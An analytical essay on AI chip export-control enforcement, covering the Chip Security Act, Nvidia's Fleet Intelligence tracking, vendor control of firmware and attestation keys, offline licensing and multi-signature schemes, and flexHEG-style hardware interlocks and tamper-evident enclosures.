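Congress took up chip tracking well before Nvidia offered it. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, introduced a House version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Supporters argued that the technology already existed. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security.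 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling his company's chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

The idea caused concern in Beijing before it became law anywhere. In summer 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator asked whether such chips contained backdoors that could give the United States access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denied that they did.

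Nvidia responded publicly in August 2025 with a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a hidden control built into a chip is a weakness that hackers will eventually find, and that a control that can disable many machines is a single point of failure. Its main example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and contrasted it with optional software that customers knowingly install and control themselves.

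The post makes a good argument against secret controls and remote shutdown. The argument is much weaker against location checks, because answering a timed message does not let anyone turn the chip off, as Nvidia's later product shows. The post also relied heavily on the software being optional. It will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the United States, although they will still know what they are installing.

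The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. The Act does not prescribe one technology. Infobae, drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three ways to comply: site inspections, sworn declarations by companies, and a "ping", in which the chip signals its location when it comes online. Inspections would work for data centres that stay off the internet for security reasons.

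The three options depend on different parties. A sworn declaration depends on the honesty of the company that makes it. An inspection by officials or outside auditors can be independent of both the operator and the vendor. A ping gives the vendor the largest role, because it depends on the vendor's keys and firmware, but MIT Technology Review considered it the hardest of the three for smugglers to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest.

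Industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he privately raised technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm Foster's account, so it rests on his word.

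The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations argued that the technology needed validation at global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund replied that nobody could validate it at that scale while industry opposed its deployment. Nvidia's own service further weakens the claim that location verification is infeasible, but it does not show that a location check would withstand a determined smuggler.

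Political pressure had grown by the time Nvidia announced its requirement. Earlier in November, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to chips. American companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The announcement came a day before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress. He had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the board had reinstated him 11 days later.

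Leaders of two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. Afterwards Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, but not specifically that they were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public that Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", as quoted in *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A year earlier Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent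 smuggling.

The Chip Security Act was still a bill in early December. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it, along with related measures, to the annual defence bill. Meeks plans further public hearings after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which would reveal where a chip is but would not disable it. He says that in 2027 he will propose a law requiring a licence to operate an advanced processor, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects. In 2025 he spoke of a similar aim, stopping chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. A Reuters story reproduced on SemiWiki described that as technically more complex than location checks. Nvidia's objections to built-in controls apply much more strongly to Foster's licensing plan, because whoever issues the licences could shut down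 a customer's data centre by withholding them.

### Why a government might leave the job to Nvidia

Fleet Intelligence already exists and is free to use. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A government tool would need a budget, staff and years of development, and would still depend on Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

Nvidia also knows things about its chips that nobody else does, including which firmware versions are genuine and which chips it has sold. It has operated hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, which should help it tell a broken server from a suspicious one.

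The company can also put pressure on customers. It can refuse further sales, and it told Tom's Hardware in March 2026 that it gives no service or support to diverted systems. Some customers may want the tool anyway. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs. But he criticized the new American rules in general for putting honest, properly vetted customers through another layer of compliance.

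An American regulator can reasonably value all this, because it has legal power over Nvidia and a rough check on many chips may catch more smuggling than an excellent one that nobody has built. But the 100,000 figure measures how many chips the tool covers, not how many smugglers it has caught. Those chips belong mostly to customers who signed up before they had to, presumably for help with maintenance, and smugglers were probably less likely to sign up.

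### The seller as watchdog

The obvious objection to vendor-run tracking is that Nvidia has little to gain from finding violations. With each one, it may lose a customer and face tighter rules and questions about what it knew. In March 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren described statements by Huang and other Nvidia executives about diversion as "materially false or misleading", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. They cited Huang's assurance that customers "monitor themselves very carefully". Nvidia denied knowing of the smuggling scheme that prompted their letter and said it complied strictly with the rules. In October it was still calling the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

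Nvidia is more likely to do too little to detect diversion than to falsify a location report, and none of this shows that it would falsify one. Huang told the Senate that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them. A company can meet this standard by not suspecting its customers.

Nvidia replies that it has strengthened its compliance. It has set up a board committee on export controls and created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. Reporting to the board is useful because an officer who answers only to the chief executive would find it hard to overrule him on a large sale. But the other two security chiefs Nvidia announced report only to Huang, and all three work for the company that makes the sale.

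Physical inspections would be a better safeguard. Suppose 5% of the sites with clean Fleet Intelligence reports have lost chips. If BIS visited 60 randomly chosen sites with clean reports, it would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>) of finding at least one with missing chips. Even a small agency might manage 60 visits. The inspectors would have to choose the sites themselves and check the chips without relying on Nvidia's dashboard. Nvidia has promised to continue its own visits to customers after delivery, but these cannot serve as a check on Nvidia.

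Nvidia also decides whom the requirement covers. As worded, it applies to non-US neoclouds but not to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, so a smuggler could avoid it by setting up a buyer that does not rent out chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has given no starting date and disclosed no penalty for refusing. It is also unclear whether anyone will investigate when a chip stops reporting, even though a smuggler's easiest move is to uninstall the agent. The Chip Security Act would at least make tracking a legal duty that Nvidia could not narrow or drop when political pressure eased.

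Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips don't move. Separate Commerce Department rules cover remote access, and a regulator would need the cloud companies' customer records to enforce them.

Operators also have reason for concern, because the agent sends Nvidia data on how busy their chips are, how much power they draw and how often they fail. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine data, and anyone can check the code. But that data is commercially valuable to Nvidia, which sets the price of the next generation of chips and runs its own cloud service. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a version that sends only identity and location, since temperature readings, for example, aren't needed for an export audit.

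Rival governments have a more basic objection, that the tool serves the American state, and American safeguards do not answer it. Closer supervision of Nvidia by Congress or BIS makes Washington trust the tool more, but it makes Beijing trust it less. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang said that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully". A Chinese regulator could quote both men to support the objection.

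A Chinese operator can read the published code to confirm that the agent has no command to shut down a GPU, and could monitor network traffic to see what the agent sends. But the agent runs on top of Nvidia's firmware, and reading the agent's code won't show what that firmware can do.

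## Who controls the firmware

The fastest way to add a control to chips already in data centres is to change their firmware. Petrie (2024) estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that developers could build a basic chip-licensing system in about three months and a more robust one in six, and that operators could install it as an update. A version with its own hardware would take two to four years to reach new chips, and the old chips would still be in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the vendor starts work to displace the rest in leading AI development.

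Nvidia did something comparable in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Petrie thinks this was probably harder than licensing, because the cards had to distinguish mining from other work.

A regulator that wrote its own licensing code couldn't install it without the vendor's signature, because secure boot blocks unsigned code whether it comes from a regulator or a dishonest operator. Petrie and Aarne note that other companies make some of the components around an accelerator, so a control in one of those might not need the main vendor's help. An all-Nvidia rack has few such components.

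### What the vendor can change at each step

A verifier who accepts a signed report from a chip relies on a series of steps that begins in the factory. Nvidia's GPUs are an example of how these steps work together.

During manufacturing, Nvidia sets a secret value in the GPU's fuses, which are circuit elements that nobody can reset. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes how each GPU gets a device identity key in this way, along with a certificate that marks the GPU as a genuine Nvidia product. Nvidia could keep a copy of the key. It could also certify a key that was never in any chip and use it to sign reports for a GPU that does not exist. Inspectors could not detect either practice by taking real chips apart.

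When the GPU starts, code in its permanent memory checks the vendor's signature on the rest of the firmware. The vendor can't change the permanent code after the sale, but it can sign any firmware, including a version that undercounts the chip's work. Somebody still has to install that version, so in a data centre cut off from the internet, the vendor needs an operator who either cooperates or mistakes the file for a routine update.

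Rollback protection depends on a minimum version number, stored in the chip, that can only go up. Suppose the minimum is 7, version 8 has a flaw and version 9 repairs it. Until the chip's minimum rises to 9, the operator can go back to version 8 and exploit the flaw, because version 8 still has a valid signature. Petrie therefore wants the chip to include its minimum version in its signed reports. The vendor assigns the version numbers, so it could give an altered version a number high enough to pass rollback protection.

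The attestation key comes from combining the fused secret with measurements of the firmware. In simplified form:

*K* = *f*(*s*, *m*)

Here *s* is the secret, *m* is the measurement and *K* is the key. If an operator alters the firmware, *m* changes, and the chip can no longer produce the expected key. This is a good defence against the operator, but a vendor that had kept a copy of *s* could calculate the key for the approved firmware on an ordinary computer and sign reports with it, whatever firmware the chip was running.

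Five certificates connect the GPU's attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company also signs its reference values under its own root certificate. Nvidia could therefore list an altered version of the firmware as approved. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware helps measure itself, so malicious firmware might conceal what it is. To rule that out, a verifier might have to examine the memory that holds the earliest start-up code.

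Finally, the vendor records which device keys are valid. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that classes each device certificate as good, revoked or unknown. In the published example, each answer is valid for one day. By changing one entry, Nvidia could make a chip anywhere in the world fail attestation within about a day. The chip would still do ordinary work. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a Blackwell GPU releases the encryption keys for a confidential session only after attestation succeeds, so a customer could lose the use of confidential computing. Nvidia could also leave a stolen key marked as good.

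Intel offers an optional local verifier that checks GPU evidence without sending it to Nvidia, but the verifier still relies on Nvidia's certificate service and reference values. Nvidia's terms also require anyone who includes its attestation software in a paid service to get a commercial licence, so a company would need Nvidia's permission to sell independent checks of Nvidia chips using that software.

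### Offline licensing and the power to switch chips off

Fleet Intelligence uses attestation only to identify chips. Offline licensing, which Congressman Bill Foster's planned law would resemble, uses similar machinery to stop them. Petrie's design works as follows:

1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip and gives a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. The regulator signs the file with a private key.
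2. The operator loads the file onto the chip. The chip needs no internet connection, and the regulator could send the file by email.
3. The chip checks the signature, its own identity number and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. If everything is in order, the chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

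The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

Short licences give the regulator tighter control, but the chip has to record which ones it has used. Petrie suggests recording them in spare fuses, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds of these. If each licence uses one fuse and the chip has 100, six-day licences would run out in about 20 months. For the chip to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply. This would remove the need to record old licences, but every restart would depend on the regulator.

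Petrie presents the power to withhold licences as a safety measure, because a regulator that discovered a dangerous AI capability could stop chips across the industry. A government could also use this power against a rival's data centres during a trade dispute. Operators would want to stockpile licences as protection, and Petrie proposes that regulators prevent this by requiring proof that operators have used their old licences. Without a stockpile, chips would stop sooner once licences were withheld, whether the regulator was responding to an emergency or abusing its power.

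The most important design decision is therefore who signs the licences. Petrie would probably not give this role to chip vendors, since they may not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer, but would let them deliver licences that a regulator has approved. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead suggests that chips get periodic authorisation from the "compute provider". Vendor licences have a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, cited by O'Gara and colleagues, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions in their chips.

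Even when a regulator signs the licences, the vendor can bypass the licence check by changing the firmware. In Petrie's design, the chip checks the regulator's signature with a public key stored in firmware that the vendor signs. The vendor could release a version with a different key or no licence check. O'Gara and colleagues propose storing the public key in memory that nobody can modify. This prevents the vendor from replacing the key after the sale, but the vendor still writes the code that uses it and could sign a version that skips the check.

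Some versions of licensing would give the issuer less power. A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping. In one scheme by Baker and colleagues, a verifier could see licences but not refuse them. A small, known group of the operator's own chips would approve all requests, and the verifier would monitor every message to and from that group. Sabotaging the approving chips could leave the operator with no licences, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure places.

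### Handing the signing key to a verifier

Baker and colleagues propose revoking the vendor's key and transferring approval to a verifier, which would deal with the main weakness of firmware controls. Most of the necessary parts exist. According to an Nvidia product brief quoted by Petrie, the H100's security chip supports key revocation, which is a standard function of cryptographic systems.

Cancelling a key is easier than adding someone else's, though. The product brief shows that the H100 can reject an old key, but it does not show that the chip can accept one from a foreign regulator. Nvidia states that it does not support third-party attestation certificates for the security chips in its networking equipment.

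A chip designed to transfer firmware control from the vendor to a verifier would need to store the verifier's key before cancelling the vendor's. Otherwise, nobody could update the firmware again. The verifier could then test the transfer by trying to load a harmless file signed with the old key. If the chip accepted the file, the transfer would have failed. A rejection would be good evidence that the transfer worked, but not proof, because the vendor wrote the transfer code and could have hidden a second key in it.

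The verifier would also need to understand the firmware it signed. The vendor would probably still write that firmware, since it knows the chip, and a verifier that approved finished files without seeing the source code would add little. Security fixes would take longer because each would need the verifier's approval.

The verifier also needs trustworthy reference values. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and the operator could produce these together by simulating a correct start-up inside a system that keeps the operator's code confidential. Both would need a separate reason to trust that system. If it relied on the same vendor's confidential computing, they would again depend on the vendor, which the transfer was meant to prevent.

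For the operator, the transfer only gives the vendor's powers to the verifier. American and Chinese companies would be equally unlikely to accept a signing key from the other country.

### Requiring several signatures

No single party has to control the firmware if the chip accepts only updates that several parties have signed. For example, Nvidia, the United States, China, the European Union and an international agency could each hold one key, and the chip could require signatures from any three of them.

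Any three of the five parties can force through an update that the other two oppose, and any three can block an update by refusing to sign it. Nvidia can do neither alone. But the US government can give Nvidia orders, so the two may act as one party with two keys, and they would then need only one ally. If the agency signed an update with them, China and the EU could not stop it.

If an update needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *k* parties can force it and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. Raising *k* makes updates harder to force and easier to block. It therefore makes it harder for thieves to force an update with stolen keys, but more likely that lost keys will block one. The last two columns of the table assume, for illustration, that each key has an independent 2% chance of theft and an independent 2% chance of loss.

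| Signatures needed | Parties who can force an update | Parties who can block one | Chance that thieves can force an update | Chance that lost keys block all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 9.6% | Under 0.0001% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | Under 0.0001% | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | Under 0.0001% | 9.6% |

Requiring three of five keys does well on both counts, as long as the keys are independent. If all five parties kept their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw in that model could expose all five keys.

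Major powers may still reject a three-of-five signing rule because it lets others outvote them. Aarne and Petrie expect such states to insist on a veto, so they focus on a scheme in which every approver must sign. Nobody could then impose a rule that throttled one country's chips. But new safety rules would come slowly, and the approver most willing to take risks would in effect set the limit for everyone.

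If firmware updates expire, any approver who can veto new ones could shut down every chip in the scheme, including a rival's, by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie want each update to expire, perhaps after three months, so that operators can't stay on old rules indefinitely. A device without a valid update would lock. To prevent one approver from forcing a shutdown, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the existing firmware.

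Extensions can be abused too. Suppose all five parties agree on stricter firmware, and three of them then secretly sign an extension of the old version for their own data centres. Their chips cannot detect that newer rules exist. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody can secretly approve two versions for the same period, but they leave the details to further research.

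Licences need different rules from updates, because withholding a licence stops a chip straight away. Petrie suggests two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign each one. With five regulators that means four signatures, so any two could shut a data centre down by refusing to sign. A lower threshold for renewing licences and a higher one for changing the rules would protect operators better. O'Gara and colleagues list multi-party licensing as an open research question.

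All these schemes also depend on the people who make the chip. In Aarne and Petrie's version, someone loads the approvers' public keys during assembly. The code that counts the signatures must be in memory that nobody can change, or be subject to the same signature rule. Otherwise the vendor could replace it with code that requires only one signature.

### Several copies of the device-key list

The vendor's record of valid device keys is easier to share than its signing key. The vendor, the regulator and each participating state could keep their own copy, adding the public key of every chip as it leaves the factory. To compare copies, each party would calculate a short digital fingerprint of its whole list, which would differ if even one entry had been changed. Public logs of website certificates work in a similar way and help expose certificates issued in secret.

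With shared lists, the vendor could not disown a chip by quietly deleting its key, because the other copies would still contain it. The vendor also could not add keys later for chips that don't exist without the other holders noticing. If inspectors counted 100,000 chips leaving the factory and the list had 100,050 entries, the vendor would have to explain the 50 extra keys.

The comparison can't show whether the vendor kept a copy of a private key, because the public list would look the same either way. The parties would also have to agree on what happens when one of them wants to cancel a key. If any party could cancel keys alone, it would have the power over other people's chips that Nvidia has now.

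### Open designs and outside reviews

Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust, as promising projects that a future monitoring device could use directly, but note that such projects usually have limited resources. Chipmakers can build Caliptra into a larger data-centre chip, and Nvidia co-founded the project with AMD, Google and Microsoft.

A vendor that builds Caliptra into its chips still chooses the vendor key that each chip will recognise, and still certifies the chip's identity. Caliptra can also require a signature from the chip's owner, which would stop the vendor from changing the firmware without the owner's approval. But in AI monitoring the owner is usually the operator that the verifier is checking, so the second signature would help the verifier only if the verifier held the owner's key or shared control of it.

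Open designs are also not yet well established in accelerators. In 2025, Baker and colleagues considered it an unsolved challenge to develop thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot and confidential computing, and another to get them adopted in leading AI chips. In August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* still described attestation that led to the manufacturer's own root.

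Security companies can review firmware even when the vendor keeps it closed. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre equipment, runs a programme called S.A.F.E. in which a vendor hires an approved security company to examine its firmware. The reviewers publish a short report with a fingerprint of the version they examined. A verifier can check whether a device is running reviewed code by comparing this fingerprint with the one in the device's attestation.

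Outside review of firmware would be a real improvement on reference values that only the vendor has checked. However, the vendor chooses and pays the reviewers, and each review covers only one version of one device's firmware. A server could run reviewed firmware on its network card and unreviewed firmware on its GPU. The review doesn't test whether the chip's circuits match their design, and the vendor can sign a new version the next day. A verifier could reject unreviewed versions, but it would then have to wait for a review before accepting an urgent fix.

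Petrie recommends that people with no ties to chipmakers review and attack any licensing firmware before its release, because a vendor may prioritise low cost and avoiding disruption to customers. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to do this. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, and Nvidia said it had no programme to reward outsiders who report flaws. However, Petrie and Aarne say that Nvidia appears to have used mathematical proofs to verify security code on its GPUs' internal processors.

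### How well these protections have held up

Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security "mixed at best". They cite secure boot failures at Apple, SpaceX, Nvidia and others, and several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated leading companies' protections. By Intel's count, researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. The count may be high partly because people are looking harder.

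Secure boot has become harder to bypass on some products. Owners of early iPhones could often get around it, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. But Apple can update its phones directly. An AI chip operator who wants to keep a flaw can decline to install the fix, unless the chip's firmware expires.

The design of AI chips may make security harder. Experts told Baker and colleagues that they prefer a separate area of the chip used only for security, because a simpler part is easier to protect. But Nvidia's GPU System Processor also has other duties. Companies also have commercial reasons to choose speed and an early release over security, and one expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade them otherwise.

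SecurityWeek and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) report that in 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to servers defeated confidential-computing protections from Intel and AMD and undermined attestation, including for Nvidia GPUs.

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures in response to the 2025 findings because physical attacks are outside the scope of its technology. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering either.

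This limit is reasonable for ordinary customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mainly wants protection from hackers, other customers and dishonest administrators, and can rely on guards and locked doors for the rest. A verifier cannot rely on those, because the operator it is checking controls the building and employs the guards. The vendors have excluded the attacks that a cheating operator is best placed to carry out. They also decide whether to fix the weakness, and a Chinese or European verifier has little power to make them.

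Attestation can also fail to ensure that a remote user is connected to the machine they checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a widely used way of combining attestation with encrypted connections. The user can receive valid evidence from a genuine server while their data goes to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. For a verifier, the danger is similar to that of a smuggled chip with a stand-in server in Malaysia, because authentic evidence may come from the wrong machine.

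Vendors can repair many firmware flaws with an update, but not flaws in a chip's circuits or permanent start-up code. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs, roughly one year's shipments of Nvidia's data-centre chips, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. If a flaw that updates can't fix were found after states had based an agreement on the chips' own reports, the states would have to pay for replacements, accept weaker evidence or find a way to check the chips from outside.

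## Monitoring devices on the network path

One way to check accelerators from outside is to monitor the data entering and leaving them, because the traffic between chips carries a lot of information about a large training run. A network tap copies or samples this traffic. An interlock is more powerful because all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it, and it can block the data as well as record it.

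### The flexHEG proposal

The most complete design for an interlock is in a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). David Dalrymple came up with the concept, and Petrie and colleagues developed it in a three-part series for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

In a flexHEG system, a sealed enclosure holds the accelerator, all its memory and a second, much smaller chip called the guarantee processor. Data and instructions can reach the accelerator only through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that it can read. The guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules and signs a certificate of the result. A certificate might state that the operator trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. With different firmware, the guarantee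 processor could also stop a job that breaks a rule.

Separating the guarantee processor from the accelerator makes auditing much easier. An accelerator is complicated, its design is a trade secret, and its designers care most about speed. The guarantee processor can be simple, and its designers can publish everything about it. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU, about 0.5% of the GPU's capacity, but they think less might be enough. It would also have its own clock, so a verifier would no longer depend on the vendor's firmware for the timestamps in a log.

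The interlock records what goes into and comes out of the accelerator, so there is less need to understand or trust what happens inside it. A designer of a new accelerator would therefore have to share less information, and the same guarantee processor could in principle monitor both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

Interlocks could work together, for example, to count the computation behind a model. The total has to include the work of every accelerator that contributed results, even indirectly. Each interlock keeps a list of those accelerators, with a count of operations for each, and sends the list ahead of any data it passes on. The next interlock adds any new accelerators to its own list. If an accelerator is already on the list, the interlock keeps the higher of the two counts.

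Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. If each instead kept a list with a separate count for every accelerator, the lists would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take only about 30 MB.

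An operator might try to cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new job as ordinary training data, resetting the operation count to zero. To prevent this, the interlocks would record a digital fingerprint of all data from outside. An auditor could confirm where the data came from, or the rules could require the operator to wait before using it. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per job and a wait of three months between jobs, an operator who needed ten jobs to reach 10<sup>27</sup> would take more than two years.

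### Secure enclosures

Without an enclosure, an operator could wire around the interlock. One kind of enclosure has a fine conductor winding through its walls. Sensors measure the conductor's electrical properties, which change if somebody drills through it. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and checks for changes in how they travel.

When the sensors detect tampering, the enclosure can erase its secret keys or destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that could be added to an existing accelerator and would send a damaging voltage through the chip. Another option is to scatter thousands of tiny one-time switches through the chip, but only the chip's designer could do that. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. That separation partly answers the objection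 to kill switches, but whoever controls the guarantee processor's rules could still stop the chip from working.

Some enclosures could work without a battery by deriving a secret key from tiny physical irregularities in their walls. Breaking the wall would destroy the key, and the chip could no longer decrypt something it needs, such as its firmware. But Petrie and Aarne point out that one rogue employee of the accelerator's manufacturer could leak the firmware, and a state that obtained it could unlock all its chips. The enclosure's security would therefore depend on the vendor keeping the firmware secret, even if the enclosure were made independently.

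A chip-sized enclosure has to fit the particular accelerator and let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat. One that holds a whole server tray or rack is probably quicker to develop, especially if it follows a standard size, but an attacker who opened it would reach many accelerators at once.

Repairs are also harder with a large enclosure, since opening it for maintenance gives the operator a chance to tamper. Cankaya and colleagues assume about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure about every 29 days. Restarting would fix some failures, and the rack could include spare GPUs. Spares work better in Nvidia's NVL72, where all the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where each chip passes data to its neighbours and one failure disrupts the routes.

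In April 2025, four security devices on the market, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures. They cannot say how much effort each device would take, which matters because a method that took weeks of laboratory work per chip would be of little use to a state that wanted to alter 10,000 chips.

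### Four ways to add the controls

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of giving an accelerator these abilities. They differ greatly in how much they require from the vendor.

| Approach | What changes | Help needed from the accelerator's vendor | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The guarantee processor becomes part of the chip or its circuit board | A great deal: the vendor has to redesign the product | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Does nothing for existing chips |
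| Retrofitted hardware | Somebody adds a device or replaces an existing part | Less: mainly technical information and permission to connect | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward | Easier to detach from the accelerator |
| Firmware | Processors already in the equipment run new code | The vendor has to sign the code, and probably help write it | Among the fastest | Outsiders can't easily audit a closed chip |
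| Software | The host CPU runs and records the checks | Little new work, but the checks rely on the vendor's keys | Limited versions exist | The operator can run other software instead |

The estimate for integrated hardware combines two periods. Vendors might need one to four years to add the controls to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful in leading AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The second period could be longer if the industry's computing power grew more slowly, because the new chips would take longer to outnumber the old ones.

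Integrated hardware offers the best protection against the operator, who would have to alter signals inside a chip, but it leaves the vendor in control of the design, manufacture and probably the keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the guarantee processor to its own block of the chip and publishing its design so that outsiders could check it. Building it into the high-bandwidth memory would at least involve a different company. Memory makers are already trying to add processors to their products. A processor there would have direct access to the model and would be easier to use with different makes of accelerator, but the accelerator's designer would still have to adopt the new memory.

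Retrofitting gives outsiders the most scope to act alone. Petrie and Aarne describe a $10 million to $100 million programme in which an independent group would develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor, a way of logging computations, and software that checks the logs against the rules. Their estimates for these parts add up to at least 52 person-years and perhaps more than 90, excluding the work of combining them into a working system. If that proved difficult, deployment would have to wait until designers built the controls into their accelerators.

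### Why the network card is the favoured place

For a retrofitted interlock, Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Any job too large for one rack has to send data through NICs. Modern NICs also have much of what an interlock needs, including programmable processors and encryption hardware that can handle 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes (GB), a second. They can also read an accelerator's memory directly.

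Amazon's Nitro system is a commercial precedent. It uses Amazon's own network cards as a security barrier between customers who share a machine, and Nvidia did not have to redesign its GPUs for this. However, large cloud companies have their own methods of setting up clusters and encrypting traffic, and replacing them with a flexHEG version would be expensive. A new network card also has to match the speed of the old one, or it will slow down the whole cluster.

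The NIC's biggest limitation is that traffic on the fastest links, the NVLink connections within a rack, never reaches it. A developer could therefore train a model inside one rack while the NICs recorded very little. To make the NICs a true interlock, the enclosure would have to surround the whole rack, with its 72 backend NICs as the only way in or out. The separate connections to storage, the internet and the management network would also need securing.

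It would be easier to plug a guarantee processor into a spare storage-drive slot or to replace the server's management module with one. Neither location is on the main data path, so a device there would be less likely to disrupt the cluster. But an operator could more easily feed it false readings, because the real data would not have to pass through it.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Interlocks can also control which accelerators work together by encrypting everything that leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe the following procedure:

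1. The operator declares a map of the cluster, showing which devices will send data to which others.
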